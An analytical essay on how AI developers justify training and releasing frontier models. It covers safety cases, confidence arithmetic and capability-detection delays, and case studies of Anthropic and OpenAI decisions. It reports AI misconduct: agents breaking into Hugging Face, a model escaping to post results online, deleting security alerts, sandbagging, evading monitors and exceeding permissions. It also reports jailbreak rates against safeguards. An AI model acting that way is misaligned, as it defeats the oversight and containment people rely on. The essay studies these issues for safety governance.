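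Defenders can point to the safety record. Daniels (2014) wrote in *The Efficacy of DO-178B* that no passenger aircraft had been lost in an accident ascribed to software failure, which he called comforting and surprising. But Rushby estimates in *Explaining Certification* that 100 million flight hours by the Airbus A320 family without a catastrophic software failure can, alone, support a claim of only about one failure per 100 million hours, ten times the permitted rate. By the formula that Littlewood and Strigini derived for an observer with no other knowledge, such a record gives only a 9% chance of another billion hours without a failure.

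Evidence about how a system was developed can supply some of the confidence that testing cannot. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) proposes that following a standard gives engineers reason to believe that a program has no faults at all. If they are 95% confident of this, the program has at least a 95% chance of never failing because of a fault, however long it runs. Each year without a failure raises their confidence, because a faulty program would have had another year in which to fail. This is a better argument than inferring a failure rate directly from good practice, but someone must still justify the initial 95%.

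Aviation's software safety record also includes serious failures. New Electronics' *Meeting critical aerospace requirements with DO-178B* describes a 2005 Malaysia Airlines flight on which a software error let a Boeing 777 use data from a failed sensor, and the aircraft made manoeuvres the pilots had not commanded. The developers had not considered every possible input when they tested the software. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after flight-control software responded to faulty sensor data by repeatedly pushing the nose down. That software largely did what its designers had specified, and checking a program against its requirements does not make it safe if the requirements themselves are dangerous.

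Nobody knows how much of the good record is due to the standard. Cautious design, experienced staff and a strong safety culture may have contributed as much. Daniels warned that an industry that does not know why its process works might stop doing something essential. Graydon and Holloway of NASA describe relying on an unproven standard as an experiment, and an unplanned one if nobody carefully collects the data to assess it. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, also expects certification to become harder as aircraft systems interact more.

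AI developers have much less evidence to substitute for a test they cannot run than aircraft engineers do. Aircraft engineers can link code to written requirements, but a language model's behaviour comes from training, and nobody has written a requirement for each of its billions of parameters. Developers also can't claim that a model has no faults when repeating or rewording a request can get a harmful answer that the model usually refuses to give. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that the most advanced AI has no equivalent of the aviation software standard DO-178C, so developers must decide for themselves how much checking is enough.

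Process checks are better suited to the software around a model, such as access controls, activity logs and the sealed environments used for tests. This is ordinary code whose requirements people can write down. Anthropic blamed misconfigured evaluations for its models' break-ins in 2026, and process checks can catch that sort of mistake.

### Arguing that a system is safe

A safety case includes test results and process records, but it must also explain why they are sufficient. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) traces the method to industries such as energy and transport. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that following design rules did not make companies examine the safety of their own systems. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to show otherwise. The paper divides a safety case into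 four parts and sketches an example for an AI model.

| Part | What it states | In the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The system and the conditions under which the case holds | A model that anyone with a free account can use online, with an AI assistant that flags suspected misuse to staff |
| Objectives | What counts as safe enough | Less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more |
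| Arguments | Why the objectives are met | The model is not capable enough to cause serious harm, even if it tries |
| Evidence | What supports each claim | Test results, outside testers' reports, expert advice and forecasts of later improvements |

The scope in this example allows for a year of better tools and prompting, and some further training. If the model improves by more than that, the developer must write a new case. A developer also can't base its case on having followed its own frontier safety framework. It has to explain why a model that stays below the framework's thresholds is safe enough.

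*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four safety arguments that an AI developer could use. The last column shows what happens to each if testers cannot rule out a dangerous capability.

| Argument | Claim | If the rule-out fails |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe even without safeguards | The argument fails |
| Control | The safeguards would prevent a catastrophe | It can stand if neither users nor the model can get around the safeguards |
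| Trustworthiness | The model could cause a catastrophe but will not | It can stand if good behaviour in tests carries over to use |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the model safe | It can stand if the advisers are competent and trustworthy |

Inability is the simplest argument because it does not depend on how people use the model. The developer identifies ways in which someone could cause a catastrophe, designs proxy tasks for them, and shows that the model fails these tasks even after extra training on them. This assumes that the testers are about as good as the model's users at finding dangerous methods. Clymer and colleagues consider that assumption particularly hard to justify, and millions of users will have far longer to look than the testers did.

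When Anthropic could not rule out the danger from Claude Opus 4, it in effect switched from an inability argument (the model cannot cause the harm) to a control argument (safeguards will prevent it). But a control argument also requires the developer to rule something out, because it must show that neither users nor the model can evade the safeguards. OpenAI found that models of GPT-6 Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, which weakens a case that relies on those monitors.

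A capable model can be trustworthy, but the evidence for trustworthiness is harder to get. Clymer and colleagues mention two problems: rare inputs that testers never try, and differences between the test setting and real use. The argument fails entirely if the model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Clymer and colleagues expect that a good case for the trustworthiness of advanced models will probably require fundamental research advances. Deferring to AI advisers raises the same difficulty, because the developer must first show that the advisers are trustworthy.

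As models become more capable, the simplest argument is therefore likely to stop working first, and developers will likely need the other arguments before anyone knows how to support them fully. OpenAI has proposed safety cases for training runs, so safety cases may also have to cover decisions made before there is a model to test.

### How much confidence a safety case deserves

A safety case can be well argued and still be wrong, so the person deciding on a release also needs to know how likely that is. Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate this for part of a case claiming that a model could not help much with cyberattacks. The part had seven components, all of which had to be true. If they are independent, the confidence in the whole is the product of the confidence in each, so reaching 95% requires about 99.3% for every component:

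0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95.

If a developer is 99.3% sure of each of seven components, multiplying those figures makes it about 95% sure of the whole case. Adding up the doubts is more cautious but gives nearly the same answer, since 7 × 0.7% is about 5%. If the developer were 95% sure of each component, it could be only about 70% sure of the whole by multiplying, or 65% by adding up the doubts. Barrett and colleagues suspect that developers would find 99.3% very hard to reach, especially for claims about the future, and a complete case would have many more than seven components.

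They note that a developer might do better with several different arguments for the same claim. If two independent arguments are each 90% likely to be sound, there is only a 1% chance that both are unsound. But if both rely on the same tests, and there is a 5% chance that the model was hiding its abilities in them, confidence that at least one argument is sound falls from 99% to about 94%. A third argument would then help more if it didn't rely on those tests.

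Doubt about the argument can also affect the overall risk far more than the risk figure that the argument supports. Suppose a developer argues, with 95% confidence, that the annual chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10 million, as in the example by Buhl and colleagues. If the argument is wrong, the chance might be 1 in 1,000. The overall chance would then be about 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is 500 times the stated figure. Lowering the stated figure to 1 in a billion would barely change this result, but halving the doubt about the argument would nearly halve the overall risk.

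Someone still has to choose the percentages. Barrett and colleagues propose having language models act as a panel of experts who estimate them, so that others can repeat the exercise and inspect the reasoning. However, the estimates may all contain the same error, particularly if the models learnt from similar data. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put credible numbers on confidence, but thought the attempt was worthwhile, mainly because it can improve the safety case.

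### Hidden assumptions and confirmation bias

People who write a safety case usually want the system approved and tend to look for evidence that supports approval. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whom Clymer and colleagues cite, warned that safety arguments often leave out important dangers and that reviewers may not notice what is missing. For example, a reviewer can check each step of an argument about stolen passwords without asking whether an employee might leak the model.

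The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed 14 people, shows how a long clean record can displace a proper safety assessment. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that preparing it had become largely a paperwork exercise, because the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway after 30 years of successful flying.

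Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", which would direct attention to how a system might fail. Clymer and colleagues recommend using both. An independent team would write the case against the AI system, the two sides would debate, and a regulator would decide. They also want regulators to fund these teams, so that at least as much expert effort goes into finding dangers as into defending the system. Barrett and colleagues similarly recommend outside challengers explicitly tasked with finding flaws in the developer's reasoning.

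These reviewers would need access to evidence that developers now often keep to themselves, and they could still miss a danger that nobody has thought of. Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. But if a developer writes down its assumptions, an outsider can at least find the weak ones and ask for proof.

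### What AI developers would need to build

The nuclear laboratories can calculate a margin because they have a physical model of a warhead, although four of its settings come from old tests. No comparable theory predicts from an AI model's training what it will do in an untested situation. A developer can measure a model's score on a test but can't calculate how far the model is from deceiving its users.

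A warhead also stays much the same for decades, and the laboratories worry about small changes such as ageing materials and replacement parts. AI developers may retrain a model within months to change what it can do. They could rely more on old evidence if they made smaller changes between releases, but they would need a way to measure how similar two models are. The nuclear laboratories had not solved this problem for warheads in 2009, when the National Research Council asked them to find ways to measure similarity.

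The easiest substitute for AI developers to build is a record of how often their experts are wrong. Before each release, a developer could write down the capabilities and behavior it expects from the model, and later count the releases that brought a serious surprise. The break-in at Hugging Face would presumably have counted as one. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 30 releases without a serious surprise to show that fewer than one in ten brings one. At four releases a year, that would take one company more than seven years, but twelve companies that pooled their records could do it in about eight months.

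## How have AI companies decided on release when they could not rule out a danger?

AI companies have had to decide whether to release models without a record of how often their experts are wrong. Between May 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released several models that they could not show were below one of their own danger thresholds. Each time, the company treated the model as if it had crossed the threshold, added safeguards and released it.

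### Biological weapons

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under a stronger safety standard, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), because the company could not tell from proxy tasks how much the model could help a novice build a weapon. ASL-3 is meant to hold up against sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. Anthropic had released all its earlier models under a baseline standard, which meant training them to refuse dangerous requests and protecting their weights from opportunistic thieves.

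Anthropic could apply this standard promptly because it had started building the protections early. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but the company expected that a model in the near future might. A company with safeguards ready can apply them when it is unsure whether a model needs them, instead of having to delay the release or hope that the tests come out well.

The safeguards mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past a model's protections for many different requests. Anthropic worries most about those that would extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a dangerous field. Programs called classifiers block such uses in real time, and more powerful classifiers check for jailbreaks afterwards. Anthropic exempts some users from the blocking, so the protection also depends on choosing those users well.

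By September 2026, the open question at Anthropic had moved to a higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The company found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, the lower threshold, but not CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. If the tests missed something, only the CB-2 finding could leave the model with too little protection, because only that finding rules out a danger.

OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels, High and Critical. In July 2025, the company released ChatGPT agent, which could use a computer terminal and connect to a person's other applications. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, the threshold for High. It treated the system as High anyway and switched on the corresponding safeguards. OpenAI made the same decision for GPT-5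 the following month and explained it in nearly the same words.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised the decision about ChatGPT agent. NTI's *Risky Business* calls the decision the kind of precaution that new technologies need and a model for other developers. NTI still had questions about whether OpenAI's framework would prevent misuse without hindering useful work.

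More than a year later, OpenAI had still not resolved the doubt. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of whether the model could help a novice with laboratory work. The company took the pass marks from human experts' scores.

| Test | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
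| Hands-on knowledge for each stage of making a biological weapon | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column counts every refusal as a correct answer, because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some of these questions and a refusal can hide knowledge. This gives an upper limit on what the model knew. It changed the third result from a fail to a pass, so Astra passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI again rated it High as a precaution. OpenAI added that laboratory studies with people, like the harmless-virus trial, might still change the conclusion.

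It may be a long time before anyone knows whether Astra is dangerous. OpenAI thinks that two of the three tests the model passed may have become too easy to be informative. The company also has less reason to investigate once the safeguards are in place. It would keep them if it learnt that the model was dangerous, so a study would be worth doing mainly if OpenAI might otherwise remove them.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

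In February 2026, OpenAI applied the same reasoning to cyberattacks. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines High capability in this field as removing the bottlenecks that limit large-scale attacks. A model could do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the search for useful software flaws and ways to exploit them.

OpenAI studied past attacks that did severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying an attack through from start to finish, and working consistently enough to operate at scale or escape notice. It chose professional hacking puzzles to test the first skill, simulated networks to break into for the second, and real flaws in web applications for the third. The company considers passing all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating, because they leave out much of what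 makes a real attack difficult. The simulated networks, for example, lack the defences and monitoring of a hardened target.

Earlier models had failed at least one of the three tests, and OpenAI had ruled out High for them. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three. It broke into 12 of the 15 simulated networks, while its predecessor broke into 8. A model passed a network if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex found a key that the testers had left in a log by mistake and used it to delete the security alerts it had set off. It failed that scenario after OpenAI fixed the mistake. It also solved none of the scenarios in a set of multi-stage attacks from Irregular, a security company that tested the model.

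The evidence was therefore mixed, and OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as calling it the first model that "hits" High for cybersecurity, but the company's own document leaves open whether it does.

OpenAI's earlier decisions that its models were not High now look less secure. It had decided that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was not consistent enough to be High, but it reports consistency scores of 87% for that model and 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex. With 34 problems and three attempts at each, the difference is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. On Irregular's three sets of shorter challenges, the older GPT-5.2 Thinking did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex, though Irregular ran it with different software. The gain on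 the simulated networks was larger and may reflect a real difference in ability. But failing one of three imperfect tests does not show that a model is far from dangerous, and OpenAI gave the benefit of the doubt to every model that failed one.

### GPT-6 Astra

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, its highest level, in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use in which the model acted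 as an agent.

OpenAI then tried to collect the missing evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, but the company suspected that its training data included some of the answers. OpenAI describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one that it recalled from 2024. The company built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. While attempting it, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

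In the most direct test, Astra attacked a widely used browser and the core of an operating system in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It gained higher privileges on the operating system in less than 12 hours.

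Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI gave more weight to its own experts' findings. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical, but judged the safeguards good enough for release. Astra began reaching customers two days later.

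In cybersecurity, OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a positive finding in 25 days, while its doubt about biology had lasted over a year. This is probably because a company can test a model's hacking ability by letting it attack the company's own copy of a browser, but cannot test its help with biology by letting a novice grow a dangerous virus.

Learning that the danger was real affected OpenAI's decision less than one might expect, and it released Astra with restrictions. Vetted defenders can apply for a version called Daybreak Blue, which refuses fewer requests. OpenAI reports that the ordinary version completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a working demonstration of an attack, while Daybreak Blue completed 92%. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview further, giving it only to selected organisations.

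OpenAI warned that its safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

### What the safeguards have to prove

In all these cases, when companies could not rule out a danger, they applied safeguards and released the model. This is a cautious way to judge what a model can do, but it makes the release decision depend almost entirely on whether the safeguards work.

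Suppose a developer believes there is a 20% chance that its model could help with a weapon and, if it could, a 10% chance that someone would get that help despite the safeguards. The overall chance is then 2%. If the developer instead treats the model as dangerous, it assumes the first number is 100% and accepts a risk of up to 10%, whether or not 20% was a good guess. But if the chance of getting past the safeguards is really 60%, the developer is unknowingly accepting a risk of up to 60%.

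The evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards was not encouraging. OpenAI had experts attack an AI monitor that reads conversations and blocks dangerous ones. In 1,375 hours, they found 14 partial jailbreaks and six universal ones, which succeeded on all six sample requests. That is about one universal jailbreak every 230 hours, which might deter a casual attacker. But OpenAI reports that UK AISI built one in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries per request, that jailbreak got forbidden help on 77.8% of requests. OpenAI noticed that more skilled teams broke through faster, so the average over all testers is a poor guide to how long a skilled attacker would need.

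A second group of experts spent 2,151 hours looking for dangerous content that the monitor missed and found 132 examples. On a deliberately difficult set of conversations, the monitor caught 88.8% of the answers it should have caught, but 75.9% of its alarms were false. OpenAI lists the false alarms among the remaining risks because many of them can delay the discovery of a real attacker.

OpenAI decided that the six jailbreaks were "not blocking" and that it would fix them. It gave three reasons for judging the remaining risk small enough: further jailbreaks would be hard to find, people who found one would still have their accounts monitored, and OpenAI could respond quickly to any that became public. The second reason is partly convincing, since a person who sends the same forbidden request 200 times is easy to notice, but OpenAI gave no figure for how often it catches such people. The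 ten-hour jailbreak also makes the first reason hard to accept without knowing who the likely attackers are.

OpenAI had more evidence for Astra, which refused 91.5% of requests in a test of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison overstates the improvement, because OpenAI had generated the requests with programs told to defeat earlier models. OpenAI took half the requests from an attacking program that was not used in training, to check that Astra had not merely learnt to resist familiar attacks. The test left out the classifiers and monitors that protect the released product. Without them, an attacker who tried 20 independent jailbreaks, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would have about an 83% chance that at least one worked.

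Four private companies then attacked the model with its safeguards in place, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. The result is more impressive because OpenAI had given them information an ordinary attacker would not have, such as which layer of protection had blocked a request. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help write attacks, and it added protections against them. In biology, the non-profit SecureBio found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it ought to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 17% it did not refuse may vary a good deal in how much the answers would help anyone.

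Safeguards against the model's own misconduct are harder to test. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the caveats in its account of the alignment tests to say that a lack of failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. Astra may also have recognised some of the tests.

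OpenAI added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and can stop a task. The monitor runs while the model works, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes. For some customers who connect through their own software, the monitor cannot link separate requests into one history or pause the work automatically. OpenAI had also found that models like Astra can sometimes evade this kind of monitoring when testers push them to.

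### When the tests go badly

OpenAI did hold back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that the company had shelved the planned October release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was permitted to do. In this case the company was not missing evidence, because its tests had found a problem.

Astra's cyber tests had also given an alarming result, yet OpenAI released that model. It probably treated the two results differently because Astra's concerned ability and the other concerned conduct. A developer can put safeguards around a dangerous ability, but many of those safeguards rely on the model to refuse requests and respect restrictions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment the company's "primary lever" against misbehaviour and treats monitoring as an additional layer. Alignment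 is a weaker safeguard in a model that exceeds its permissions, so OpenAI would have had to rely on monitoring.

Missing evidence about a model's conduct has so far been less of an obstacle to release than bad evidence. This gives developers an incentive to test conduct less thoroughly, because they are then less likely to find a reason to stop a release. OpenAI deserves some credit for running tests that its own model could fail.

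### Changing the rules near the limit

Critics often accuse AI companies of reinterpreting their rules when a model comes close to triggering them. OpenAI's framework, for example, appeared to require safeguards for internal use of any model rated High in cybersecurity. When OpenAI released the first such model, it wrote in its February document that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods.

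OpenAI presented this as a clarification of what it had always intended, which may be true. The narrower reading is also reasonable, since a model that cannot act alone for long is less likely to do serious damage inside the company. But OpenAI admitted in the same document that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and had to rely on substitutes. It had treated a danger it could not rule out as real when releasing to customers, but did not apply the same rule to its own staff's use of a model whose autonomy it could not properly measure.

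OpenAI monitored its internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex and thought the results suggested a low tendency to misbehave. It conceded that this would not be adequate as a formal safeguard, because monitoring could not prevent harm as it happened. Apollo Research, an outside tester, had found that the model was better at sabotaging AI research than any earlier model it had tested, and that it sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology. By September, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI was applying safeguards to internal use of Astra and wrote that its framework required them.

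A second example reflects better on the company. Shortly before releasing Astra, OpenAI replaced two of its three tests for the Critical level in biology, which concerns novel threats, with three new ones. Astra passed none of the resulting four tests, and OpenAI concluded that it was not Critical. The change made no difference to the rating, because Astra also failed the old tests, whose results OpenAI published. Although the timing looks suspicious, OpenAI says it had been working on the replacements before it began testing Astra.

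The old tests had faults. In one, the model had to pick out which of five similar proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Some early versions of Astra worked this out from a setting whose name contained "single_true". The released model scored 0%, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A generally more capable model seems unlikely to have lost the little ability its predecessor had, so the score may reflect the test's faults more than the model's ability.

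A better objection to the new pass marks is that three of them rest largely on judgment. OpenAI calls these three difficult to set and based them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, with some help from a data-based baseline in one case. Astra was far below the mark on most of the tests. The fourth test, which OpenAI kept from the old set, involves predicting how well variants of a virus shell will package. Astra scored 0.528 on it, against a mark of 0.600. If OpenAI had chosen 0.5, both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed. OpenAI is open about the marks being preliminary and expects to change them.

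### Who judges the results

In these cases, OpenAI mostly interpreted its own tests of dangerous abilities cautiously, despite the charge that companies read their own tests favourably. It counted refusals as correct answers, and it rated Astra Critical even though an outside tester had seen no success against fully hardened targets.

OpenAI was more lenient when it judged its safeguards than when it judged the model's capabilities. It treated a pass on three incomplete tests as enough for a High rating, but did not treat six universal jailbreaks as enough to delay the release. This is defensible, because no protection is perfect and the company has several layers of it. But the release depends on the safeguards, so a favourable reading does the most harm here. The decision not to delay would be more convincing if OpenAI had said before the tests how many jailbreaks, or what kind, would delay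 the release.

The company that decides whether to release a model also builds it, judges the evidence and earns money from the release. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews a report on the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. The public sees only a summary because, OpenAI says, the full report contains information that could help attackers. OpenAI also lets outsiders do some of the testing, and for GPT-5.3-Codex these included Irregular, Apollo and government institutes in the United States and Britain.

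Outside testing makes it harder to hide a bad result, and it is the reason anyone knows about the ten-hour jailbreak. But none of these testers decided what the result meant for the release. This problem was greater in Anthropic's survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6, because the company's own staff supplied the evidence and also decided what it meant.

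## Does training a more capable model need a different justification from releasing one?

A developer can test a trained model before releasing it, but must judge an untrained one by extrapolating from weaker models. The risks also begin with training, because a model can do damage inside the company, or get out, before anyone decides to release it.

### Predicting a model that does not exist

Language models first learn by predicting text, a stage called pretraining, and the training loss measures how badly they predict it. The loss is the average of −ln *q* over a large sample of text, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that came next. The loss usually falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power and data, so they can train a few small models and extend the curve to predict the loss of a large one. Suppose three small models,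 each trained with ten times the computing power of the last, have losses of 2.0, 1.6 and 1.28. The loss falls by a fifth each time, so a fourth model should have a loss near 1.02. The real curve flattens as the loss approaches a floor set by the randomness of the text, and nobody knows where that floor is.

Average scores over many tasks are also fairly predictable. If models begin to solve each of 100 tasks at a different loss, the average score rises steadily as the loss falls. But the average can't be used to predict which task models will solve next, and this matters a great deal when some tasks are harmless, like writing a sonnet, and others are dangerous, like breaking into a bank.

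An ability can appear suddenly even if the model improves smoothly. Suppose a model must get 20 steps right to complete an attack. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes the attack in about 1% of attempts (0.8²⁰). At 90% per step it succeeds in 12%, at 95% in 36% and at 99% in 82%. A developer that counts only completed attacks sees almost no successes for a long time and then a jump. Scoring each step would give an earlier warning, provided the developer knew in advance what the steps were.

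OpenAI has published its own record of such surprises. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, listed the losses of several models on the company's internal computer code alongside what the models could do. He reported the loss under its other name, log-perplexity.

| Loss | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
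| About 0.91 | GPT-4 could make good use of written reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Models gained transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A model began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Not yet reached |

Pachocki wrote that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these losses. He expects further transformative abilities in the last range, but he does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year before results came one after another. A developer that has seen only failures on a test has no trend to extend, so it can easily forecast another failure just before the first success.

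The loss also misses much of what makes a model capable, because reinforcement learning and written reasoning come after pretraining and hardly affect it. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although they came almost three years apart. A developer watching only the loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025.

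### How far tests lag behind

Developers try to reduce how far they have to extrapolate by testing checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for companies, includes a commitment to test for dangerous abilities during development and to have safeguards in place before those abilities appear. If a checkpoint can already do half of a dangerous task, developers have good reason to pause and investigate. Failure to do so is weaker evidence, since later training or better tools may bring the ability out.

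Even a well-run series of tests will notice a danger late. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of the delay. They put danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and set a threshold at 5. Let *k* be the rate at which the tests detect danger per level of the scale. If *k* is constant, the chance that the tests have still not noticed the crossing when the AI is *d* levels past the threshold is

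P(missed) = e^(−*kd*).

Their scenarios differ in how sensitive the tests are and whether anyone has built good ones for the higher levels.

| Detection rate *k* | Chance of missing the crossing altogether | Average delay if the tests catch it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 at every level | Almost zero | 0.5 levels |
| 0.5 at every level | About 8% | 1.5 levels |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | About 10% | Just under 0.5 levels |
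| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | About 40% | 1.3 levels |

The delay in the last row looks short only because it excludes the 40% of crossings that nobody notices. If the threshold lies in the range where the tests are weak, the chance of missing it rises above 80%, whichever tests the developer used below that range.

The same formula gives the required safety buffer. Suppose a developer wants a 95% chance that an alarm has gone off by the time a model reaches the threshold. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, the alarm must be set 3/*k* levels below the threshold. With a detection rate of 2, that is 1.5 levels, so the developer must stop at an estimated danger of 3.5. With a rate of 0.5, the buffer would be six levels, which is more than the distance from zero to the threshold, so no buffer is enough.

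A decision to train needs a larger buffer than a decision to release, because the next model may be much more capable than the one tested. If each new model adds one level of danger, the developer with the better tests must stop at level 2.5, but if each adds three, it must stop at level 0.5. Smaller steps between models make the same tests more useful. Bova and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring smaller steps when systems are approaching a threshold and their risks have repeatedly turned out higher than first estimated.

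In another simulation, companies cut their spending on new tests under competitive pressure. Their estimates of danger at first became more accurate, because they had already paid for tests of the next few levels. Then the models became too capable for those tests to measure, and the estimates fell far behind the actual danger just past the threshold. A few years of accurate forecasts are therefore weak reassurance if the developer has stopped building harder tests.

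These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured *k* for real tests. The mathematical model also puts every danger on one scale and assumes that tests never raise false alarms. Some of its omissions make it too optimistic. For example, if more capable AI models are better at recognising tests and deliberately underperforming on them, the detection rate falls at the capability levels where the developer most needs it.

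### Harm before any release

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 included an unreleased OpenAI model. Another unreleased OpenAI model ignored instructions to keep its benchmark results private, got onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI withdrew the model for more work but seems not to have told the public until at least ten weeks after the incident. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such cases to a test plane crashing into people who were not on board.

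Escape is only one of the dangers. An employee, or a thief who gets into the company's systems, could misuse a version of the model that has no safeguards. A model that writes its developer's code could also tamper with the experiments used to build its successor. Small changes would be hard to catch because researchers don't know what the results would have been without them.

Internal use can nevertheless supply evidence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use by the company's staff revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring before letting some staff use the model again. But it found the failures by running the model, so it had to take some of the risk that the evidence was meant to reduce.

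These risks change the calculation in the earlier example, in which holding a model back counted as zero and the stronger test was worth 0.22 per model. Suppose training and internal use have their own chance of causing a loss of 9, whether or not the model is released. At a 2% chance, the expected loss is 0.18, so training is still just worthwhile. At 3%, the expected loss is 0.27, so the developer should not train the model, however carefully it would decide about release. The weaker test was worth nothing when the only choices were full release and holding back, so with that test no risk during training would be justified.

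According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now reviews safety at three stages. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before it reaches the public. During research, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. The company now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without a live internet connection.

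### The pledge to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required the company to pause training temporarily if its scaling "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped this commitment.

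Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Second, governments had acted slowly. Third, some safeguards needed for future models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights from the most capable state attackers, which described the necessary security as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

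The last reason is the strongest, because promising to pause until an impossible safeguard exists means promising to stop indefinitely. Anthropic could have technically kept the promise by defining the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, and it deserves credit for rejecting that. The ambiguity is a weaker reason, because a company can still act when a result is unclear, as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4. But ambiguous results do weaken its case for asking rivals and governments to act too, as the company notes.

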